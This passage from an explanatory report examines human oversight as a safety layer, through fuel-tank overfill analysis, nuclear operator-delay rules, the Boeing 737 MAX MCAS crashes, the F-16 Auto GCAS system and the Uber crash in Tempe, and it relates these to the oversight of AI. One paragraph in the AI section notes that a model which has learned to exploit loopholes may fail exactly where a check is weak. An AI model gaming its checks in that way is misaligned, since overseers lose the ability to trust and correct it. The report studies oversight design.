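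The result for both layers assumes that they are independent. If the operator's mistake caused the overfill, the simplest approach in the guidance gives no credit for the same person responding to the alarm, and the interval falls back to 1,000 years. Automatic layers can also fail together. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* describes an accident at a unit that recovers fuel vapour, where the overfill protection failed because it relied on the ordinary control system, which had failed.

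### Checking is harder than answering an alarm

Participants in the last block of the heart-sound trial had a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.42, about four times the figure assumed for an operator answering an alarm. But their job was harder than a plant operator's, because no alarm signalled which recommendation was wrong.

A closer industrial equivalent to a person reviewing an AI's output is a cross-check, in which one worker confirms what another has done. The fuel-storage guidance gives no standard credit for this and warns that checking often reduces risk less than people expect. Workers may be reluctant to check a colleague, or may assume that an experienced one got it right. The colleague may also take less care, knowing that someone will check. An analyst who claims a benefit has to explain why the checker would notice an error that the first person missed. If both rely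 on the same wrong information, the check has no value, and if the analyst is in doubt, the guidance allows no credit. By this standard, an employee's approval of a draft decision would receive no credit if the employee had read only the AI's summary of the file.

### Where the figure can mislead

Operators can fall well short of 90% when many alarms sound at once. In September 2022, two employees died in a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, after workers released flammable naphtha from a vessel onto the ground. Chemistry World reports that more than 3,700 alarms had sounded in the preceding 12 hours, about one every 12 seconds, which delayed operators' responses to critical alarms. Safety+Health's *Fatal chemical release prompts safety board’s call for ‘preventive safeguards’* reports the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) finding that a device that automatically closed the naphtha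 feed valve would have stopped the overflows that preceded the release. The refinery had relied on alarms that needed a human response, along with relief valves and safety systems further downstream. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* records that the board demanded engineered controls against overfilling that do not depend solely on people.

There is also a case for keeping the operator. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017), a consultancy's conference paper, points out that a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. Automatic shutdowns can also create hazards. According to the fuel-storage guidance, closing a valve can send a pressure surge through the pipework and damage the hoses that connect a ship to the shore.

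LOPA's results are also less exact than they look. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined seven studies that fuel-storage companies had submitted to HSE. Most used some data that were inappropriate or very uncertain, and only one tested how sensitive its result was to its assumptions. In every study, some of the figures depended mainly on estimates of human error. Some analysts had divided an event into several errors and multiplied their probabilities as if they were independent, which can make an accident look far too unlikely. HSE's list of common failings includes optimistic error rates and counting the benefit of the same operator twice. The 0.1 figure is best understood as a cap on this kind of optimism, not as a measure of how well any particular operator performs.

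### Half an hour without help

Nuclear regulators also limit when an operator's response can begin to count. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, covers faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes. For these faults, safety systems should start automatically and operate without human intervention. Designers must size the equipment accordingly, for example by providing enough cooling water that nobody has to start another supply early on.

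Operators may still act during the half hour. They can start safety functions themselves, but the design should prevent them from cancelling a correct automatic action. The safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe, should not depend on what they do in that time, and any exception needs a justification. The Western European regulators' association also wants clear procedures for such early actions and regular practice in a full simulator.

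The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a similar rule for the accidents that designers must plan for. Analysts have to show that the safety systems alone can control the reactor in the short term. They don't count an operator's diagnosis or actions until a cautious delay has passed, for example 30 minutes for work in the control room or 60 minutes for work elsewhere in the plant. To count an action after that, they have to show that the operators' training, procedures, information and working conditions make it possible.

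The delay gives people time to work out what is happening, which a pilot taking over from a failed automatic system may not have. Half an hour is a convention, and regulators measure it from different moments. The European association counts from the initiating event, while ONR counts from when the operator is made aware of the problem. ONR also accepts that the rule may have little value at simpler facilities, where licensees can depart from it if they can justify doing so. The rule does not cover severe accidents beyond those the plant was designed for. For these, analysts use their best estimate of what operators can achieve.

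### Designing the hazard out first

These limits are part of a wider order of preference in safety engineering. Engineers first try to remove a hazard, then to control it with equipment, and rely on procedures and people for what is left. ONR tells designers to minimise dependence on human action and to prefer automatic safety measures to manual ones where reasonably practicable. Some fuel tanks, for example, have an overflow arrangement that prevents a large vapour cloud from forming. This removes the hazard of a Buncefield-type explosion, although spilled petrol can still burn.

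ONR is more willing to rely on people where there is time to think. Its consultation draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) accepts AI-generated material in a safety case if the owner oversees it appropriately and discloses any substantial AI influence. The owner then has to find errors in plausible material, as the physicians and teachers in the experiments did.

### How much of this applies to AI

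Plant engineers can do these calculations because they can list most of the ways a tank might overfill, and they know that closing the inlet valve makes the tank safe. The IAEA describes a reactor's safe state as one in which the core is covered with coolant, cannot sustain a chain reaction and has long-term heat removal.

A general-purpose language model often has neither a list of hazards nor a known safe state. People use it for tasks its developer never considered, and error rates measured on one version may not hold for the next. Stopping can also be unsafe, since an agent that halts halfway through moving a company's records may leave them unusable. It is also harder to show that the model and its safeguards fail independently, because a model that has learned to exploit loopholes may fail exactly where a check is weak, whereas a stuck gauge fails regardless of the safeguards around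 it.

The best reply is that a deployed application has a definable purpose even if the model inside it does not. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) develops this view from the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that leads to a loss when combined with the worst conditions around it. An analyst can therefore start from the states the system must never enter, without predicting every way the model could go wrong. In a benefits office, one such state is a wrong decision that cuts off an eligible family's income. A safe state might be that existing payments continue until an official has examined the evidence.

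Dobbe's example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities using a risk-classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. He argues that the designers would have identified the danger if they had considered what a false accusation does to a family, even without understanding every way the algorithm could fail.

His argument supports analysing hazards more than it supports LOPA's arithmetic. Leveson doubts that probabilities are the best way to understand safety, partly because accidents can arise from interactions between components that are each reliable. Still, the human layer could be easier to measure in some AI applications than in a plant, since they handle many cases and their owners can insert errors among them. A reviewer would have to catch 29 inserted errors out of 29 to show with 95% confidence that their PFD is no higher than 0.1, and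 299 out of 299 to show that it is no higher than 0.01. The result would apply only to errors like the inserted ones. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the quality and speed of the intervention, the reviewer's mental workload and whether the system recovers, as well as detection.

The reply is weaker for a general-purpose agent, whose purpose changes with each request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every step such an agent takes. It recommends human decisions at set points, based on how risky and reversible the action is, with fewer approvals as the agent proves reliable. Reversibility can partly replace the nuclear half hour, because people have time to think if they can still undo the action. Reliability on ordinary tasks is a weaker reason to remove a check, because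 it may reveal little about the risk of a rare, serious failure.

Nuclear practice also supports the case for human oversight. Automatic protection works best against faults that engineers have foreseen, and for accidents that the plant was not designed to withstand, analysts go back to estimating what people can do. If many of a general-purpose model's failures are unforeseen, it may need human oversight more than a fuel tank does, but people can help only if the system fails slowly and visibly enough for them to respond.

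## Aircraft: the Boeing 737 MAX and automatic ground-collision avoidance

Boeing's safety analysis for the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automatic function on the 737 MAX airliner, relied on pilots to deal with a fault almost at once. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, expect a reactor to stay safe for about half an hour without its operators' help. MCAS played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter takes control from the pilot for a few seconds to avoid hitting the ground. Its maker credits it with saving 13 pilots.

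Neither function uses machine learning. MCAS followed a fixed rule, and *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS contains no neural network. But their designers, like those of an AI system, had to decide what data each function would act on, how much control it would have and who would correct its mistakes. The comparison is also clearer than most between AI systems, because engineers could read both functions' rules in full.

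### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, in redesigned housings. Boeing found that the engines and housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added MCAS to counter this upward push.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the original version of MCAS in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Once the angle fell, it moved the stabiliser back. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels. If the measured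 angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading from one without checking it against the other. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that Indonesia's accident investigators listed this reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors. A faulty sensor could report a high angle whatever the aircraft was doing, and MCAS would then push the nose down again after each correction by the pilots.

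### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. As the nose lifted for take-off, the captain's stick shaker began vibrating the control column to warn of a stall. The airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed, and the first officer had to ask air traffic control how high the aircraft was.

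When the flaps were fully up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew reversed the movement, and five seconds later MCAS pushed again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every push but only partly corrected the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. If the attempts were independent, a crew with a 99% chance of fully correcting each push would have an 82% chance of correcting 20 in a row.

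A different crew had landed the same aircraft safely on its previous flight, with the same sensor error. After the nose had been pushed down several times, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain turned off the electric trim with two cut-out switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately and turned it off again. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. This flight is the best evidence that the human fallback could work, but the crew's actions did not remove the fault. The captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light to an engineer, and the next crew took off with the same sensor error.

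Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading rose to 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor read about 15. The stick shaker started and the instruments disagreed, as on the Lion Air flights. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain partly corrected this and then fully countered a second push, but the aircraft was still out of balance from the first.

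The crew discussed the cut-out switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the nose up. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* adds that the engines stayed at take-off thrust and that the crew eventually could not overcome the nose-down movement. The recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests someone had turned the switches back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

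Investigators disagreed about how much responsibility the pilots bore. The Ethiopian report gave one probable cause, the repeated nose-down commands that followed incorrect sensor data. According to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, the American investigators at the NTSB wanted the crew's handling of the emergency counted as a cause too. The NTSB also pointed out that Boeing had sent all operators information about MCAS four months before the crash. It concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off the sensor.

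The NTSB's objection has some merit, since another crew had survived the same kind of fault. But by the time of the second crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had issued an expanded procedure for pilots to turn the cut-out switches off and leave them off. The Ethiopian crew identified the right switches, and the aircraft still crashed. If a bird did cause the false reading, the case against the design is stronger, because aircraft regularly hit birds.

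### How the assumed fallback hid the defect

Before regulators certify an airliner, its manufacturer rates how serious each failure would be, and a more serious rating brings stricter requirements for the equipment. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The NTSB found that this rating assumed the pilots would promptly recognise the movement, counter it with the ordinary controls and, if it continued, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

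Boeing's assumptions were the same for all its models and consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance. Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, reports that Indonesian investigators found the guidance assumed pilots would respond within three seconds; the Lion Air pilots took longer.

The assumed pilot response therefore lowered the failure's rating as well as serving as a second layer of protection. The lower rating relaxed the requirements that might have exposed the weakness of a single-sensor design. In terms of the formula for remaining harm, Boeing's analysis relied on a high catch rate to justify a function that could turn one sensor fault into a long series of errors.

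Boeing did test pilots in a simulator, but the tests reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser, not the sensor fault that could cause it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the controls grow heavier, but they did not have to deal with the stick shaker or the airspeed and altitude alerts that the same fault would set off. Even without these distractions, pilots might not respond quickly. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports a congressional committee's finding that Boeing assumed pilots would respond in about four seconds, although its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault in simulators.

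British rules for fuel depots would not have allowed so much credit for the pilots' response, especially to alerts that depend on the failed sensor. On the 737 MAX, the faulty sensor triggered MCAS and also set off several alerts that made the cause harder to find, so the human safeguard was weakest in the situation where Boeing most needed it.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a fault could produce before they assume an immediate and correct response from pilots. It also wanted the FAA to develop better methods for validating such assumptions. In 2002, a joint FAA-industry study had found that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

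### What the redesign changed

The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps retracted. On both accident flights, the difference was far larger. MCAS also acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column.

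Comparing two sensors can show that one of them is wrong, but not which one. MCAS therefore stops when they disagree, which is safe because the pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A fault that affected both sensors in the same way could still make it respond wrongly. Checking whether a reading is physically plausible might catch some errors, such as a reading of 74.5 degrees, because an airliner climbing away from a runway does not fly at that angle to the oncoming air. An error of 20 degrees, as on the Lion Air flights, is harder to detect without a second reading.

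Boeing had avoided extra simulator training for pilots who moved to the MAX, which made the aircraft cheaper for airlines to operate. Before the MAX returned to service, the FAA made simulator sessions compulsory. Pilots had to practise handling a runaway stabiliser with the manual trim wheel, and a false angle-of-attack reading at take-off that also made the airspeed unreliable. Pilots are still the fallback in the redesigned system, but they now practise for the fault and have less to correct if it occurs.

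### An automatic function that takes over from the pilot

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. They may pass out when a hard turn drains blood from the brain, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate too closely on a target. Fabara, writing for the Air Force's 412th Test Wing, counts 34 such crashes of US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

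Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path from navigation data and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force article, the system first prompts the pilot to avoid a predicted collision. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity (5 g), then returns control once the path is safe. Shapiro describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet, and his instructor called three times for him to recover. The aircraft was less than four seconds from the ground when Auto GCAS pulled it up.

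The first requirement of the automatic ground-collision avoidance system is to do no harm: it must not make the aircraft uncontrollable or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot. The second is not to interfere with low flying, weapons delivery or close formation. Preventing a collision comes third. The first two requirements also matter for safety, because a sudden 5 g manoeuvre at the wrong moment could itself cause an accident, and the pilot can switch off a system that keeps interrupting.

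*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists more detailed requirements. Auto GCAS must monitor the equipment it depends on and must not start a recovery if any of it has failed. It must also stay inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and whenever the aircraft's speed is too low or its angle of attack is too high. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one manually or turn the system off.

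### Finding the last safe moment

To avoid interfering, Auto GCAS waits until the last moment it can still recover the aircraft. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) gives two conditions for a recovery that is neither too early nor too late. The aircraft must use the strongest manoeuvre it is allowed, and the lowest point of its path must just reach the edge of a safety zone above the terrain.

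A simplified calculation shows how much height this takes. Suppose an aircraft dives at speed $v$ and angle $\gamma$, waits $t$ seconds before it starts to pull up, and then follows a circular arc at $n$ times the force of gravity. Over flat ground, it loses about

$$h = v t\sin\gamma + \frac{v^2(1-\cos\gamma)}{(n-1)g}$$

An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres a second loses about 470 metres of altitude in a 5 g pull-up. Each second of delay adds 177 metres. If the aircraft needs one second to roll upright, the system must act about 640 metres (2,100 feet) above the safety zone. A ten-second delay would add almost 1.8 kilometres to the altitude lost in the pull-up. The Air Force Safety Center described to Popular Science two real cases in which pilots lost consciousness. The system engaged at about 2,600 feet in one and 4,000 feet in the other.

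A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and an alert pilot may not have time to respond to one. Bainbridge preferred automatic protection against failures that unfold within seconds, which fits this hazard well. But the automatic recovery starts late, leaving little room for error in the terrain map, the aircraft's position or its predicted climb. Pilots can choose a level of protection, but a larger safety margin causes more unwanted recoveries when they fly low on purpose.

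### The record and its limits

By the autumn of 2010, the Air Force Research Laboratory had completed 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. If real emergencies resembled the tests, this would show with 95% confidence that a recovery fails less than 0.2% of the time, compared with the 10% failure rate assumed for the plant operator. The test figure covers only recoveries that the system started, not emergencies in which it would wrongly stay inactive.

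The system entered service on the F-16 in 2014. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, AFRL credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the count at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of the company's Israeli division cited the same figures as Lockheed Martin in December 2026 when she announced that Israel would install the system on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

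These counts come from the system's developers and leave out crashes it failed to prevent, so they don't show what share of potential crashes it prevents. Some of the pilots might have recovered without help, although that seems very unlikely for the unconscious student. AFRL, one of the developers, estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into terrain, which account for three quarters of deaths among F-16 pilots. The confirmed cases at least show that the system works outside tests.

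The long delay before its introduction also did harm. Shapiro reports that a version was working in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of data on crashes by disoriented pilots. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out flying hours, which are needed to calculate accident rates. When he added them, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because the pilot reacted too slowly or was incapacitated. Digital maps improved during those years, so nobody can say how many of the 24 deaths in Fabara's count an earlier version would have prevented.

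Auto GCAS does not protect against collisions with other aircraft, which account for about 24% of F-16 losses, according to Wetsig in *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. A version that covers both ground and midair collisions has passed flight tests, but it needed a suitable data link between aircraft before it could enter service. Pilots may also come to rely on the system too much. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites research in which most pilots trusted Auto GCAS, and a comparison of novices and experienced pilots that raised the possibility that novices were complacent.

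The US Navy is adopting similar protection. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) describes successful tests of an automatic recovery system on the Navy's older F/A-18s. Aviation Week (2026) reports that the Navy will install Auto GCAS on newer ones.

### Why one function failed and the other worked

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
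| Data | One angle-of-attack sensor | Two sensors, with a comparison | Navigation data and a terrain map |
| Response to a detected fault in its data | No check | Stops acting | Does not start a recovery |
| Duration of its control | Repeated pushes while the reading stays high | One push per event | One recovery, then returns control |
| Pilot's role | Recognise and stop a wrong activation | Same, with less to correct | Fly the aircraft, with the option to override |
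| Main test of the fallback | Simulator sessions without the sensor fault's alerts | Simulator training that includes them | 1,670 automatic recoveries in flight |

The greatest difference between the two systems is that pilots had to correct MCAS when it acted, while Auto GCAS corrects the pilot who is flying. Auto GCAS is a runtime guard in which a person takes the place of the untrusted component. If it detects a fault and stays inactive, the pilot loses some protection but can still fly the aircraft normally, whereas the original MCAS made a flyable aircraft dangerous when it acted on a false reading.

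Auto GCAS has at least as much power as MCAS. It takes over the flight controls and performs a violent manoeuvre, whereas a crew could reverse a single push from MCAS. Auto GCAS can act only under narrow conditions and for a short time, which restrains its authority. Such limits are useful only if the function can detect when they apply, which depends on the monitors that check its equipment.

MCAS addressed a narrow, well-understood hazard, and its rule was reasonable as long as the sensor was right, but that was not enough to make it safe. Its designers had modelled how the aircraft would behave at a high angle of attack, but not what would happen in the cockpit as a whole when the measurement was false. The original MCAS had very little domain competence, because it could not detect unreliable data or stop by itself. The crashes are therefore strong evidence against automation that lacks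 these abilities, but weaker evidence against systems that have them.

The two cases also do not show that people make poor safeguards in general. One Lion Air crew diagnosed a fault that the aircraft's designers had not prepared them for. Auto GCAS has an easier task in some ways, since the ground does not move and engineers can calculate how an F-16 will climb. It can protect a pilot from terrain without understanding the mission, but it cannot choose a target or decide whether the flight should continue. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* proposes a version that learns its recoveries by trial and error. It might handle more complicated situations, but engineers could no longer work out its behaviour by reading a fixed set of rules and would have to rely more on tests.

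## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: a test driver as the last safeguard

Self-driving software relies partly on machine learning, so its developers find many of its faults only by testing it. In 2018 Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing such software on public roads in Tempe, Arizona, with one employee behind the wheel of each car to correct the software's mistakes. On the night of 18 March, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The test driver had a television programme playing on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

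### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It was doing about 44 mph on a dry, lit road with a 45 mph limit. Herzberg was crossing from the left, at a place without a crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the approach from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
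|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
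| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The test driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software used an object's recent positions and a goal typical of its class to predict where it would go. A vehicle's goal was usually to continue along its lane. Unknown objects had no goal, and the software predicted that they would stay where they were. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions, so it kept treating a woman walking across the road as something that had just appeared.

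Recognising Herzberg as a pedestrian might not have been enough, because the software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing a road only near a crosswalk. It could have predicted from her movement that she would cross, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Uber's test drivers routinely met people crossing elsewhere, and Uber did prepare them for this hazard by using motorised dummies to simulate such pedestrians in training.

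This was a gap in domain competence, which Uber later closed by revising the software. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and took into account that pedestrians might cross anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, it recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. A company's simulation of a crash it has already studied is weak evidence that the software would prevent others, but it suggests that the car's sensors had collected enough information to avoid hitting Herzberg.

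### The second without braking

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they programmed the software to hold off braking for one second in an emergency, which they defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt increase in braking. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the test driver a chance to take over, but the software did not alert her when it began. If hard braking could still prevent a collision after that second, the software applied it. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

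The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. A car that brakes at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$ over a distance $d$ arrives at a speed of

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2ad}$$

The car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph). Immediate braking at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. At the harder rate police measured for this car on this road, it would have stopped in about 21 metres, just short of the pedestrian. Both estimates are optimistic because brakes take time to reach full force. Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could increase, and under that limit the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph, so removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little. Uber later removed the delay, let braking increase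 four times as quickly and allowed the car to brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision.

The Volvo also came with its own automatic emergency braking, which was in effect a runtime guard. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, without replacing everything it could do. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a track test by the British firm Thatcham Research, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed substantially before hitting it.

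Like the original version of MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, the design depended on a prompt human response to a fault. The pilots had a few seconds after MCAS acted, but the alert in Tempe sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. The test driver could have prevented the crash only by noticing Herzberg without the software's help.

### The test driver and the company

An attentive driver would probably have noticed Herzberg. When the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, she was in clear view under the streetlights. The NTSB calculated that a driver would have had between two and four seconds to see her and start braking.

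While the car was moving, the test driver spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. On the previous loop, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records show that she had not touched it.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the test driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross the road at that spot while impaired by drugs. The probable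 cause does not mention the software's failure to recognise Herzberg. The NTSB reasoned that software under development will make mistakes, so the safety of a test depends on the layers of protection around it.

The NTSB called the driver's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. By the time of the crash, she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB concluded that "humans are very poor at" monitoring automation.

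Complacency does not fully explain her behaviour, since she started the programme before the car reached a public road and knew that Uber could dismiss her for using a phone. Her choice was deliberate, unlike the fading attention of people who are trying to watch the road, but it was foreseeable. In less than a year, Uber had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, even though it checked video from inside its cars infrequently. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's videos before the crash.

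Uber had also made her job harder. Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second employee, who sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave this task to the driver, partly so that it could run more cars, and drivers had to look away from the road to use a tablet. The second employee might have become complacent too, but a driver would find it hard to watch television with a colleague in the next seat.

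When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a camera system now sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

### Who took the blame

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged the test driver with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

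In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents and their press coverage, and called this kind of outcome a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when the whole system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. A summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, notes that this may be accidental or deliberate. In Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column, John Naughton applies the idea to the Uber driver, the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner.

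In the months before the Tempe crash, Uber's managers and engineers could have kept a second employee in the car, reviewed the videos of test drivers, made the software allow for people crossing the road, or resolved the conflict with Volvo's emergency braking. Volvo's simulations suggest that its braking system alone would probably have saved Herzberg. None of these measures required anyone to stay alert for hours, as the test driver had to, but she was the only person who faced criminal charges.

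Describing the test driver as powerless is much less convincing. She could take control at any moment by braking or steering, and she had time to do so. On the night, she was the person best placed to prevent the crash. The pilots of the two 737 MAX aircraft fit Elish's description better, because they were struggling with a malfunction that their instruments made hard to understand. Treating a distracted driver mainly as a victim of the system, with little responsibility for the crash, also gives the next driver less reason to put the phone away.

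These arguments are largely compatible, because her responsibility does not reduce the company's. Her choice may justify a conviction, but a company that relies on thousands of hours of human attention should still expect some of its drivers to stop watching the road. The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, recognized both points. It named her distraction as the probable cause and directed most of its criticism at Uber. The criminal case dealt only with her choice. Punishing her may deter other drivers, but it does not repair the software or restore the missing safeguards.

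### Supervision in cars on sale today

Uber's drivers were trained employees, and the company could watch them on video. Car makers now depend on ordinary customers to do similar work. With partial automation, a car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible for avoiding hazards.

Many of these cars also monitor the driver, but the monitoring can be easy to satisfy. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in 2024 that killed three people. In both, a car using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph at night. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. In each case, another driver had swerved around the same vehicles moments earlier, although one of those drivers then lost control and hit a barrier.

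Ford's system warned drivers who looked away for too long, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer. In San Antonio, Texas, the driver kept looking at the car's infotainment screen, with only brief glances at the road. Such a timer might also have missed much of the Tempe driver's behaviour, since 16 of her last 23 downward glances lasted less than three seconds. Ford's monitor also could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight, which may have mattered in the other crash, in Philadelphia. That driver was also speeding and impaired, so better gaze monitoring might not have been enough. Newsday reports that prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence.

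The NTSB concluded that the United States urgently needs performance requirements for driver monitoring. It also criticised Ford for letting drivers turn off automatic emergency braking while the car was steering itself. The braking system probably could not have handled a stationary vehicle at such speeds in the dark, so both safeguards were weak in the same conditions. According to Shepardson, Ford pointed out that one of the drivers had been drinking and said it would seriously consider the recommendations.

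Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* also requires the driver's constant attention. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) upgraded its investigation of the system in March 2026. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla about nine crashes in glare, fog, dust or similar conditions. NHTSA wants to know whether the software detects when its cameras can no longer see well enough and warns the driver in time. The agency has not concluded that the cars are defective.

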